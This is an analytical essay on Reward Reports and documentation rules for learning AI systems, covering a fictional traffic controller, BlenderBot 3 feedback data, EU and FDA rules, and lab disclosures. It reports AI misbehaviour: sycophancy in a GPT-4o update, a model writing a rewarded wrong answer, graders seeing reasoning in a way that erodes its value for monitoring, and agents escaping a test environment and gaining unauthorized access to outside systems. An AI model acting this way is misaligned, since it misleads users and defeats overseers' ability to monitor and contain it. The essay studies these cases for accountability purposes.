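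$$r = 25 - |25 - 20| - 0.1 \times (0.2 + 0 + 0.5) = 25 - 5 - 0.07 = 19.93$$

The speed term adds 5 to the penalty and the headway term only 0.07. Even a car touching the bumper in front would add at most 0.1, as much as a change of 0.1 meters per second in traffic speed.

Neither this formula nor the controller's observations include vehicle type. The controller observes each subscribed car's speed and lane, and the speeds and headways of its neighbors. But the reward can still favor some vehicles over others. Suppose the 20 meters per second is an average over eighteen cars moving at 21 and two heavy diesel vehicles moving at 11. If the two heavy vehicles take another road, the average rises to 21 and the reward goes up by 1, about fourteen times the entire headway penalty. Gilbert and colleagues do not explain why their imaginary controller holds diesel vehicles back, but training on this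 reward would encourage that behavior.

### From October 2020 to June 2021

| Version | Date | What officials recorded | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 October 2020 | tests in simulation only | first draft of the report |
| 0.2 | 1 January 2021 | trial on the real road begins | meetings and retraining every six weeks |
| 0.3 | 14 February 2021 | performance below what simulation had predicted | simulated road lengthened from 500 to 800 meters |
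| 0.4 | 1 April 2021 | controller holds back diesel vehicles | diesel throughput and congestion added to the oversight metrics |
| 0.5 | 15 May 2021 | "significant decline" in both diesel metrics | nothing |
| 0.6 | 12 June 2021 | residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets | task force set up; drivers and residents listed as stakeholders |

Version 0.3 comes closest to what the BlenderBot instructions describe. The average reward on the road fell short of what the simulation had predicted, which led to a technical review. The designers could either revisit the model of how human drivers behave or lengthen the simulated stretch of road, which Gilbert and colleagues call the planning horizon even though it is a distance. Caltrans engineers judged from 2019 data that the driver model was representative of this road. They concluded that 500 meters was too short for typical jams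 to develop, so the designers chose 800. The gap between predicted and actual reward then appeared to close.

Recording the rejected remedy was also useful because the report already listed an assumption worth rechecking when the trouble with diesel vehicles came up later. The driver model was calibrated to typical traffic, and heavy vehicles accelerate differently.

On 1 April, Caltrans told the public works departments of Oakland and Berkeley that the controller was subjecting diesel vehicles to "behavior throttling", or holding them back. The three agencies decided to monitor diesel traffic but left the reward and the simulation unchanged, because accidents had not increased and drivers had not complained. The decision was defensible on the evidence they had, but they set no threshold for the new metrics and did not record what they expected over the next six weeks. For example, they could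 have written that they expected diesel throughput to stay within 10% of its January level and would revise the driver model if it did not.

By 15 May, both throughput (the number of vehicles leaving the controlled area per hour) and congestion (the number of vehicles on a given length of road) had fallen. If the controller had only slowed the diesel vehicles, throughput would have fallen while congestion rose. The fall in both suggests that the vehicles were going somewhere else. The officials noted the decline and made no change.

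Four weeks later, 72 days after Caltrans had first reported the throttling, the two cities called an emergency meeting. Residents near Emeryville, a small city west of the exit, were complaining of much more noise and slightly more air pollution from diesel vehicles on residential streets.

### Tracing the cause, and failing to act on it

At the emergency meeting, Caltrans officials reviewed the changelog and concluded that the controller was discouraging diesel vehicles from using the exit. Without the April and May entries, they could easily have blamed something else. An official who had only the residents' complaints might well have suspected navigation apps first. Elsewhere in the same report, Gilbert and colleagues describe how these apps overloaded small streets in Los Gatos, another Californian town, by sending drivers onto them.

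The entries showed that the throttling came before the complaints and that diesel traffic at the exit fell in between, but this did not settle the matter. The officials recorded no stronger test, such as switching the controller off for a week and counting the diesel vehicles on the residential streets. The successful diagnosis illustrates what Gilbert and colleagues hope a changelog can do, but it is not evidence that one does it, because they invented the whole story, including, to their credit, a failure.

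That failure had little to do with missing information. Under the report's rules, Caltrans should record the size of any significant shift in an oversight metric, its best explanation for the shift and the controller version in use at the time. If possible, it should also propose an alternative design or a return to an earlier one. The entry for 15 May uses the word "significant" but includes no size, explanation or proposal. Caltrans and the cities were supposed to agree on what counted as significant, but the report contains no sign that they did.

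The complaints were not on the list of triggers either. The list includes collisions, near misses, security breaches, new ordinances, staff turnover in the public works departments and a referendum on how either city is governed. The simpler MovieLens report lists user complaints as a trigger. In April the agencies had considered complaints, but only from drivers, and the people who eventually complained were residents. Emeryville was not a party to the agreement, so its residents had to complain to Oakland and Berkeley.

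Meanwhile, the controller would have kept learning from the same reward. The agreement called for retraining after every regular meeting, so the controller would have been retrained twice between the April finding and the emergency meeting. No entry after version 0.3 mentions retraining, so a reader cannot tell which policy was running on a given day. Officials who log only changes to the design will miss changes that come from behavior feedback, even though the form was supposed to cover them.

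Instead of fixing the controller after the diagnosis, the officials gave the new task force two more regular meetings to recommend changes. If the six-week schedule held, the deadline was in early August, more than four months after Caltrans first reported the problem. According to the evaluation section of the same version of the report, the system was within its desired thresholds on key performance metrics. The system could meet those thresholds and still have the problem, because diesel vehicles on residential streets do not lower the reward.

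### Slips in the example

The report on the controller contains several mistakes that its authors evidently did not catch. One is a matter of arithmetic. Each simulation run lasts 3,600 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, which Gilbert and colleagues put at 1,800 steps. The correct number is 18,000:

$$3600 / 0.2 = 18{,}000$$

The step length is probably right, since the authors also equate 700 steps with slightly over two minutes, which implies a step of about 0.2 seconds. An engineer who copied the figure of 1,800 steps would train the controller on runs of six minutes instead of an hour, and six minutes might be too short for the jams to develop.

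A second mistake concerns the diesel finding. Under known failure modes, Gilbert and colleagues write that the changelog first documented it in version 0.3. But the entry for version 0.3 does not mention diesel vehicles. The finding appears in version 0.4, which is also the version they give under engineering tricks. If the earlier date were right, the agencies would have waited 118 days instead of 72. The date also matters for diagnosis, because the designers lengthened the simulated road in version 0.3 and an investigator would want to know whether the throttling started before or after that change. Gilbert and colleagues write that every earlier version had the problem, but they give no evidence.

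The accounts of what happened to the diesel vehicles also conflict. Congestion among them increased according to the failure modes section, but declined according to the entry for version 0.5. In the first account, the vehicles are stuck near the exit. Only the second, in which they have left, fits the residents' complaints.

Other slips come from updating one part of the report and not another:

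- The officials added diesel metrics in version 0.4, but the list of oversight metrics in version 0.6 does not include them.
- The year's meeting schedule is supposed to come first in the changelog, and it is missing.
- Two entries record updates to sections called "Intended feedback" and "Computation footprint", which the report does not have.

The formula for the simulated drivers also contains a mistake. As printed, it gives a driver who is catching up with a slower vehicle a *smaller* desired gap, because the paper defines the difference in speed the wrong way round.

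These errors don't undermine the proposal itself, and an invented example probably got less checking than a working document would. But its five authors were writing about a system with six versions and no real traffic, without the pressure of an emergency meeting. Staff at a busy agency would probably make more mistakes. They happen because the same fact appears in several places, and someone who corrects it in one place has to remember the others. A program could check the arithmetic, copy the settings from the controller's own files and flag references to missing sections. People would still have to write down the agencies' reasons for leaving the reward alone in April, because a program could not supply them.

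Whoever keeps the changelog should also keep every old version of the report. The stakeholders section of version 0.6 contains a warning that the controller might treat heavy vehicles with unusual acceleration unfairly. If the warning was already there in January, the agencies foresaw the problem and then neglected it, but if someone added it in June, it was hindsight. Gilbert and colleagues published only version 0.6, and its changelog doesn't show when the warning was added.

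### Conditions for a changelog kept by hand

The imaginary agencies made only a handful of design changes, so when something went wrong there were few possible causes. Gilbert and colleagues open their paper with a much harder case. Citing press reports, they describe how Facebook balanced hundreds of parameters in its policies and updated them several times a day. According to a former employee, its data scientists could not trace bad effects back to the changes that caused them. At just two updates a day, a six-week interval would contain 84 changes with overlapping effects. A complete changelog would still help, but reading it would not be enough to find the cause.

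The controller also had an identifiable owner, Caltrans, which ran it, kept the records and had the authority to change it, so the cities knew whom to call to a meeting. But Caltrans also had discretion over whether the report included shifts in the oversight metrics and comments from the public. An owner with something to hide could leave out the entries that mattered in June. The cities' right to contest the system's performance every six weeks offers some protection, but only if they get the figures.

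Residents could complain about this harm because they heard the diesel vehicles and knew which public office to contact. They would have been less likely to notice the slight rise in air pollution alone. Gilbert and colleagues list other road users whom the controller might treat unequally, including cyclists and homeless pedestrians, some of whom would find it much harder to get an emergency meeting called. For harms like these, the agencies would need to choose an oversight metric in advance and set a threshold that obliges someone to act.

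Finally, weeks could pass between revisions without the damage becoming irreversible. The six-week schedule reflected the priorities of the two city departments, with Caltrans's consent, rather than an estimate of how fast the controller could do harm. All three agencies also had to attend regular meetings. The six-week schedule was already too slow for the residents near Emeryville, and it would be useless for a system whose tasks or rewards change within hours.

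## Who has filled one in, and what such documents achieve

No company or agency is known to have written and maintained a Reward Report for a large system of its own. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the four worked examples themselves. The traffic report describes an imaginary deployment, the MovieLens report is a reconstruction, and the MuZero report covers a game-playing research program. Only the BlenderBot 3 report covers a product that a large company was offering to the public at the time.

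In 2023 Gilbert and colleagues announced that they were building reports on popular systems with the help of community contributions, and they set up a public repository with a template and a guide for contributors. In January 2026 their website still advertised for interns, named no adopters, and described Nathan Lambert as about to join DeepMind for the summer of 2021. Some companies may keep similar records in private, but outsiders can't use those to hold an operator to its stated expectations.

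### The report on BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The chatbot ran on a language model with 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and remembered earlier conversations. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI promised to improve the model using people's feedback and to release the conversations to researchers. The chatbot was a good test for Reward Reports because Meta's declared purpose in launching it was to get feedback on its behavior.

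Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that the chatbot became offensive within days of its public release. The headline called it "occasionally anti-Semitic". Meta defended the launch by saying that only a public trial could produce the data it needed.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote the Reward Report with Soham Mehta. They corresponded with the chatbot's designers but worked largely from what Meta had already published, including research papers, a model card and a logbook of results and decisions. Some answers therefore read like an outsider's best guess. For example, one answer includes the qualifier "to my knowledge" when stating that nobody can build the chatbot into other products. Where the form asks who completed it, the answer lists eighteen people who built the chatbot but nobody who wrote the report.

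| Question | Answer in the BlenderBot report |
|---|---|
| Measurement details | blank |
| Engineering tricks | blank |
| Environment details | a computer user online; nothing on states, observations or drift |
| How often Meta will retrain the model, and when | Meta had not published a schedule or clear criteria |
| How Meta will weigh users' votes against paid ratings | open question |
| Events that require an update | Meta had specified none |
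| What would make Meta take the chatbot offline | open question |

Meta had released far more about this chatbot than most companies release about theirs, but a careful outsider with help from its designers still couldn't find out what would make Meta switch it off. Gilbert and colleagues count such questions among the benefits of the exercise, but the designers didn't have to answer them, and they remain unanswered in the published report.

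One of the completed answers may mislead readers more than the blanks do. Under reward details, Gilbert and colleagues write that the reward is based on minimizing safety risk, but under performance metrics they begin with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users could give each reply. These are different objectives, and a chatbot trained only to minimize safety risk would do best by always changing the subject.

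Meta's researchers later came close to building such a chatbot. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a smaller version to respond to unsafe turns with one stock sentence that proposed another topic. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.8% to 99.4%. But the share of all replies that an automatic scorer judged good fell from 90% to 40%, because the chatbot also used the stock sentence when nothing was wrong. The researchers fixed this by varying the sentence and training the model not to use it in harmless conversations.

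The changelog is nearly empty. Gilbert and colleagues write that BlenderBot 3 had received no updates as of January 2023, five months after launch. They fill most of the remaining space with a description of a different Meta model, which they acknowledge is a separate project. They suggest that an update could be prompted by a controversy on the scale of the one over Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting offensive messages in 2016. They don't mention the controversy that BlenderBot 3 had already caused in August 2022.

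### What became of the chatbot

In June 2023 Xu and colleagues presented BlenderBot 3x, retrained on conversations with the public. They tested it on the public site alongside the original, giving both an updated safety classifier, which replaces unsafe replies with a stock response. Paid online reviewers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% of the original's. Xu and colleagues also released over 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. Meta had therefore kept its promise to learn from users and had made at least two changes that belonged in a changelog, but the published Reward Report ends before either of them. On 3 November 2023 the owner archived ParlAI, the code repository that included BlenderBot 3, making it read-only.

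The most useful missing entry would have been about the users. Hostile conversations were much rarer in the small advertised trial Meta ran before the release than they were afterward. After the launch, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive, and about 30% of participants either tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to news coverage and social media. If they are right, this is a real case of exogenous feedback with a very short loop. The chatbot's replies made the news, the news changed who came to talk to it, and Meta then had to filter those people's messages out of its training data. The environment question covers this kind of change.

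Xu and colleagues also mention a contact address on the site's help page, although the Reward Report says there didn't seem to be one. Either Gilbert and colleagues missed it or Meta added it later. Xu and colleagues say the address follows a 2021 recommendation by Dinan and colleagues. This is a small piece of evidence that written guidance can change what a company does, though this guidance wasn't the Reward Report.

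### How little the votes revealed

According to the Reward Report, users liked about 4% of the chatbot's replies. They flagged 1.15% as off-topic and 1.1% as nonsensical, and used the other categories even less often. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people voted only on exceptionally good or bad replies, in which case the chatbot could be much worse than these figures suggest.

Meta's data can be used to check this. Xu and colleagues analyzed 2.76 million replies from the launch to 17 November 2022. Three crowdworkers rated each message in a sample, and the majority decided the rating. The researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise.

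| Share of the chatbot's replies | Users' votes | Crowdworkers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Good, all conversations | 2.3% | 83.1% |
| Bad, all conversations | 2.2% | 16.9% |
| Inappropriate, all conversations | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Bad, standard conversations | 2.4% | 14.5% |
| Bad, adversarial conversations | 1.6% | 22.8% |

An operator could not get a fair estimate of the number of bad replies by multiplying the thumbs-down votes by eight, because users did not flag a constant fraction of bad replies. The last two rows show that in adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated more replies bad but users flagged fewer. Anyone who watched only the votes would have concluded that the chatbot gave fewer bad replies to people who were trying to provoke it. Perhaps people who goad a chatbot into a bad reply see no reason to complain about it.

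The votes were also noisy. Crowdworkers rated 53% of the replies that users had flagged as nonsensical, and 38% of those flagged as off-topic, as good. Over all categories, users flagged about 56,000 replies, and the crowdworkers' ratings imply that about 29,000 of these were bad. Of the 2.64 million replies without a vote, crowdworkers rated 17.5% of a sample bad, which implies about 460,000. Another 5,000 or so bad replies got a thumbs-up. The share of bad replies that users flagged was therefore roughly

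$$\frac{29{,}000}{29{,}000 + 460{,}000 + 5{,}000} \approx 6\%$$

The crowdworkers' ratings aren't definitive either, since people often disagree about what makes a good reply. But even if the crowdworkers rated twice as many replies bad as they should have, users would still have missed most of the bad replies.

The votes were still useful for training. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the crowdworkers' verdicts. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained only on users' votes, compared with 88.8% when trained on crowdworkers' ratings. Adding the votes to those ratings, after removing users whose votes looked unreliable, raised accuracy slightly to 89.2%.

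A quantity can help improve a system without being a good measure of how well the system is doing. The BlenderBot report uses user feedback as both a performance metric and an oversight metric, but the evidence supports using it only as a performance metric.

### The comparison with environmental impact statements

Mehta soon criticized the form in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), written with Anderson Rogers and Gilbert, who had led the original proposal. They write that Reward Reports fall short of tracking a system's performance on key metrics over time. The template asks which metrics matter and what people have learned, but it has no place for a regular series of measurements. The BlenderBot report, for example, has a single set of undated vote percentages, so a reader can't tell whether the chatbot was getting better or worse.

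Mehta and his co-authors compare AI documentation with environmental impact statements. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 has required United States federal agencies to write these statements for major actions that significantly affect the human environment, so that agencies consider the consequences before going ahead. The three authors argue that, in practice, officials assessed effects piecemeal and lost sight of how they added up. Those doing the assessments often had little training, and they tended to conflate a project's effects on communities with its economic effects, which are easier to define. The statements came to justify projects instead of holding anyone accountable for the effects or for predicting them wrongly.

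A company that has already decided to launch a product has a strong incentive to answer a Reward Report's questions in a way that supports the launch. The MovieLens report's defense of treating changes in taste as drift comes close to this.

Impact statements also required agencies to respond formally to every public comment, even those outside the scope of their work. This strength, which AI documentation has mostly not copied, opened up decisions that officials had previously made among themselves. A 1977 statement on storing oil in a Texas salt dome devotes fifteen pages to comments and replies, and for one project in 2020, the agencies received and answered about 59,000 comments. BlenderBot's users gave Meta about 155,000 pieces of feedback and could expect no reply to any of them. AI developers could meet a similar duty by publishing a response to each common complaint instead of answering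 every user individually.

The historical argument, which rests on a few studies from 1976 to 1991, shows that impact statements can turn into justifications. It doesn't include figures on how often that happened or how many projects agencies changed or dropped because of the statements. Without those numbers, it's hard to say whether the statements mostly failed or had modest success. The three authors find similar weaknesses in the assessments that Canada and China require for some algorithms. They cite a partly public Chinese filing, on a social media ranking system, that was so general that someone unfamiliar with the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents.

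### Standard benchmarks and sorted complaints

To fill the gap, Mehta and his co-authors propose combining Reward Reports with standard benchmarks and ongoing user feedback. They follow the example of the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which gives different language models the same tasks with the same prompts and scores them on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. An interface would collect users' comments and sort them into categories like these, and the designers would use the totals in each new version of the report.

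They compare this with how the Environmental Protection Agency handles contaminated land. Inspectors visit a site, and the agency turns their findings into a single hazard score, which lets officials compare a leaking landfill with an abandoned smelter. Sites that score above a threshold become eligible for long-term federal cleanup.

The advantage of the first half of the remedy is that the benchmark stays the same, so a change in the score must come from the system, whereas a change in users' votes may come from the users. In Meta's figures, for example, the share of replies that users flagged as inappropriate fell from 0.16% in Meta AI's launch post to 0.11% three days later and 0.10% over the period to mid-November. Gilbert and colleagues record no change to the chatbot in those months, so the decline probably reflects who was using it and how willing they were to vote, rather than an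 improvement in the system.

However, a benchmark with fixed inputs will also miss whatever is new about a system's users, an objection Gilbert and colleagues raised against model cards. BlenderBot's safety classifier shows how much benchmark results can differ from results with real users. Xu and colleagues tested the original and updated classifiers on four standard datasets and on conversations from the public site. The scores combine the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches with the share of flagged messages that are actually unsafe, and 100 is perfect.

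| Test data | Original classifier | Updated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Public site | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| WikiToxic | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Build-it Break-it Fix-it, adversarial | 86.2 | 78.7 |
| Build-it Break-it Fix-it, standard | 93.6 | 93.8 |

A report that tracked only the four standard datasets would have shown neither the weakness nor the repair, and on one of them the repair would have looked like a step backward. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original classifier, which had already blocked the unsafe replies it detected, so the only ones left in the public data were those it had missed. Operators still need to know about unsafe replies that reach the public.

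The other half of the remedy, sorting complaints into categories, relies on voluntary feedback, so it doesn't help if the people who get the worst replies don't complain. Users also wouldn't report most of what HELM measures. Someone chatting about recipes can notice a rude reply, but not that the model is badly calibrated.

A better oversight metric would come from a random sample of conversations, rated at regular intervals by people with no stake in the result. Sampling also makes the uncertainty easy to calculate. If 1.1% of all replies were inappropriate, a sample of 7,000 would usually give an estimate between about 0.9% and 1.3%. A large company could rate that many, since Meta's crowdworkers rated about 23,000 messages for one research paper. The rating instructions would have to stay the same in every round, and users would have to agree to let strangers read their conversations.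 Complaints would instead help find problems that nobody had thought to measure.

Even a perfect series of measurements wouldn't include the reasons for a change or oblige anyone to respond to it. In the imaginary traffic deployment, officials had the right metrics in May but did nothing until residents complained in June.

### Evidence from model cards

Reward Reports are too rare for anyone to measure their effects, but model cards are common enough to study. *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 analysis of about 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

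This is discouraging for a form as demanding as the Reward Report. Developers readily describe how they built a model, which they already know and which reflects well on them. Documenting limitations and evaluation takes extra work and may put people off. A Reward Report has questions on both, as well as on failure modes, recourse and mistaken expectations.

The same study also found some evidence of benefit. Its researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards had been empty or sparse, and the new cards were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. That gives developers a selfish reason to document their work, at least where users can choose between models. But downloads don't show whether anyone used a model more carefully or whether its developers changed anything after writing down its faults.

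## Laws and voluntary disclosures that ask for similar records

Developers who document their models voluntarily tend to skip the parts that take the most work. A legal duty might change that, and some laws already require answers to questions much like those in a Reward Report. European law comes closest to requiring such a report, but as of December 2026 the most relevant document it requires isn't due yet.

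### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to write technical documentation before they put a system on the market. High-risk systems include programs that screen job applicants or score people's credit, and safety components of road traffic management. *Annex IV* of the Act requires providers to give the reasons and assumptions behind their key design choices, describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", and explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. They must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, relevant changes over the system's life, and their plan for monitoring it after launch.

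Annex IV's list doesn't mention reward functions or training environments. A provider could therefore say that its system optimizes for "smoother traffic" and leave out the reward formula, although an authority could reasonably insist on more. In the imaginary Californian deployment, only the formula would have shown that the controller earned more reward by driving slow diesel vehicles away. Annex IV also has no counterpart to the oversight metric, and it doesn't require providers to say what they expected a change to do, so "Retrained on new data in April" would arguably be an adequate entry.

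National authorities and notified bodies (the organizations that certify products) can read this documentation, but the public has no right to see it. In many cases no outsider will read it before launch, because providers in most of the Act's listed categories, including road traffic, check their own compliance without a notified body, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 43*.

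The European Union has also postponed these duties, most of which were due to start in August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the categories the Act itself lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management.

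The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimization or service efficiency no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A European version of the traffic controller would be a borderline case, since its purpose is efficiency but it recommends accelerations to moving cars.

A system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This rule is hard to apply to learning systems. A credit-scoring program launched in 2027 and retrained every night could behave very differently by 2035 without its provider ever making what it considers a design change.

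### Recommenders under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act doesn't treat ordinary film or video recommenders as high-risk, but another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, covers many of them. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The terms must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the main parameters.

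A platform using the MovieLens formula could comply by writing that it ranks films mainly by predicted rating and slightly by recent popularity, because users prefer the mixture. It would not have to disclose the exact weights.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to society at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They later publish the results, with confidential material removed. The law therefore sets a reporting cadence and an update trigger, and the assessments can cover effects that a recommender's reward leaves out, including exogenous feedback. But a yearly risk assessment is too coarse to trace a bad effect to a particular change.

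### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had to document their models since 2 August 2025. Annex XI requires them to state what a model "is designed to optimise for", in nearly the same words as the list for high-risk systems. Neither list mentions rewards or training environments.

Companies can meet this duty by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends 400 words on the whole training process, including what the model optimizes for, and another 200 on how and why the developers made their key choices. A company that trained a model in hundreds of environments, each with its own scoring, couldn't describe them in that space. The form's sample answer describes the final stage of training as ten passes over a dataset of human preferences "to align the model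 with human values". It omits whose preferences these were and how the company turned them into a reward.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits companies that sign it to keep this documentation up to date and to keep old versions for ten years. An authority could therefore compare versions to see what had changed, which readers of the traffic report cannot do. The form has spaces for a version number and a date but none for the reason for an update.

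The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can request the form, and national authorities can request it through the AI Office. Each request may cover only what is strictly necessary. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter version that omits the description of the training process and the reasons for design choices, so they can't use it to find out what the model was trained to do.

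Only one of the required documents, the summary of training content, is public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider who trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference. Under synthetic data, providers state whether they trained the model directly on another model's output. They name that other model if it is on the market and otherwise describe it in general terms. The template's examples include "AI feedback through reinforcement learning", which seems to cover scores from a judge model.

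It is less clear whether the category covers a generated environment. A model may have written the tasks and the scoring program, but the agent learns from its own attempts at those tasks. Even if the category applies, the provider has to disclose only which model produced the material, not what the scoring program rewards.

The Omnibus also has a category for "AI systems that learn from their environment", a code used to record which kinds of system a notified body is competent to assess. Neither the annexes nor the two templates require anyone to list training environments or write down a reward function.

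The AI Office could still ask for such records. It gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, connects requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use among the subjects of the requests.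 She didn't mention what the companies had rewarded the agents for in training, though that would be a natural question about an agent that escaped its testing environment. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators usually approve a product as it stands on a certain day, which doesn't suit software that its makers keep retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this with the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The maker of a medical device submits the plan for approval together with the device. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides it into three parts:

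- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and which results the new version has to achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make these changes without a new application. Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs on X-rays from one brand of scanner, and its maker plans to extend it to a second brand. The protocol might require the retrained program to find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in 500 new images. If it finds only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan.

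The AI Act will have a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* describes these as cases in which a system automatically adapts how it carries out its functions. Unlike the American rule, the Act will let providers who assess their own systems approve their own future changes.

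The traffic changelog lacked a threshold and a recorded expectation for each round of retraining. An approved plan would have supplied both, and a failed test would have blocked the new version. But a plan covers only changes that someone thought of beforehand, and its tests would have caught the diesel problem only if they had treated diesel vehicles separately. People still need a changelog written afterward for surprises, and it would be more informative if each entry compared the result with the expectation recorded in the plan.

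### What laboratories publish by choice

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024, and readers can compare the wording of its dated versions. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one that explains the reasons for its principles. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to providing part of such a description. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, they must describe the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. They include this in a report on the model's safety and security, which they submit before release and update as the risks change. This part of the Code, the *Safety and Security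 Chapter* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones.

These documents explain the developers' intentions in more detail than the legal forms do, but they don't show what the developers rewarded, which can differ from what they intended. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, although the Model Spec already discouraged this. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Comparing versions of the Model Spec would not have revealed the new signal. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and its other results looked good.

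OpenAI's explanation would work well as a changelog entry because it covers what changed, what the company had expected and what it learned. But OpenAI published it only after the model's behavior had publicly embarrassed the company.

The most detailed regular disclosures are system cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, which mostly cover safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, is unusually specific about one part of training. To reduce deception, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because the browsing tool had been disabled, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. OpenAI estimated that, in conversations typical of real use, 2.1% of GPT-5's answers were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for its earlier model o3. The card therefore describes an environment, the rewarded behavior and a result,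 but it doesn't include the scoring rules or how much of the model's training took place in such environments.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a reward error in training. The answer key for a mathematics problem was wrong, and the model kept calculating 24 and then writing 48, the answer that earned the reward, while its written reasoning sounded more and more distressed. The card presents this as a finding about the model's behavior. For a Reward Report, it would be more useful to know how many other answers were wrong and what Anthropic did about them.

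Anthropic disclosed a more serious error in April 2026, in its risk report on its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because of a technical mistake, the programs that assigned rewards had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. A model rewarded in this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. The same mistake had affected Claude Opus 4.6, which was already in public use. A system card describes what a company knew at release, so corrections like this one have to be published elsewhere. Anthropic can publish them in its risk reports, which it has committed to releasing every three to six months under its safety framework.

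Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require them to justify changes to their models' rewards.

### Secrecy and gaming

One of companies' two main reasons not to publish more is competition, since a rival could copy a good training environment for much less than it cost to develop. The European Commission largely accepts this argument. According to its notice on the public summary, the template keeps confidential exactly how providers curate data and train their models. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities must also protect trade secrets, including source code, and delete data they no longer need. An authority may therefore find it hard to build its own history of a system's changes, and will depend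 on the provider's.

Margoni and King (2026) describe the result as a tiered system in which sensitive information goes to narrow audiences in confidence and the public gets what it needs to hold companies accountable. They also note that European law limits trade secret protection. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that companies can use secrecy claims to obstruct even regulators. It proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms, which would help them without giving anything to competitors.

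The other reason is gaming. With the exact MovieLens formula, a film studio could calculate how many ratings it had to buy in ten days to move a film up the list. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, after which a high score is weak evidence of the model's ability.

The risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold exact weights and current tests, but companies can stretch it too far. Video makers didn't need to see a formula to work out that celebrity thumbnails attract clicks, because they could experiment and had money at stake. Users and researchers have fewer ways to find out, so secrecy probably hinders them more than it hinders people gaming the system. Once a company has replaced a reward function with a very different one, publishing the old one does little to help cheats, and outsiders can still learn from it. The risk of gaming also doesn't justify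 withholding a system's purpose, its known failures, or the dates and reasons for changes to its reward.

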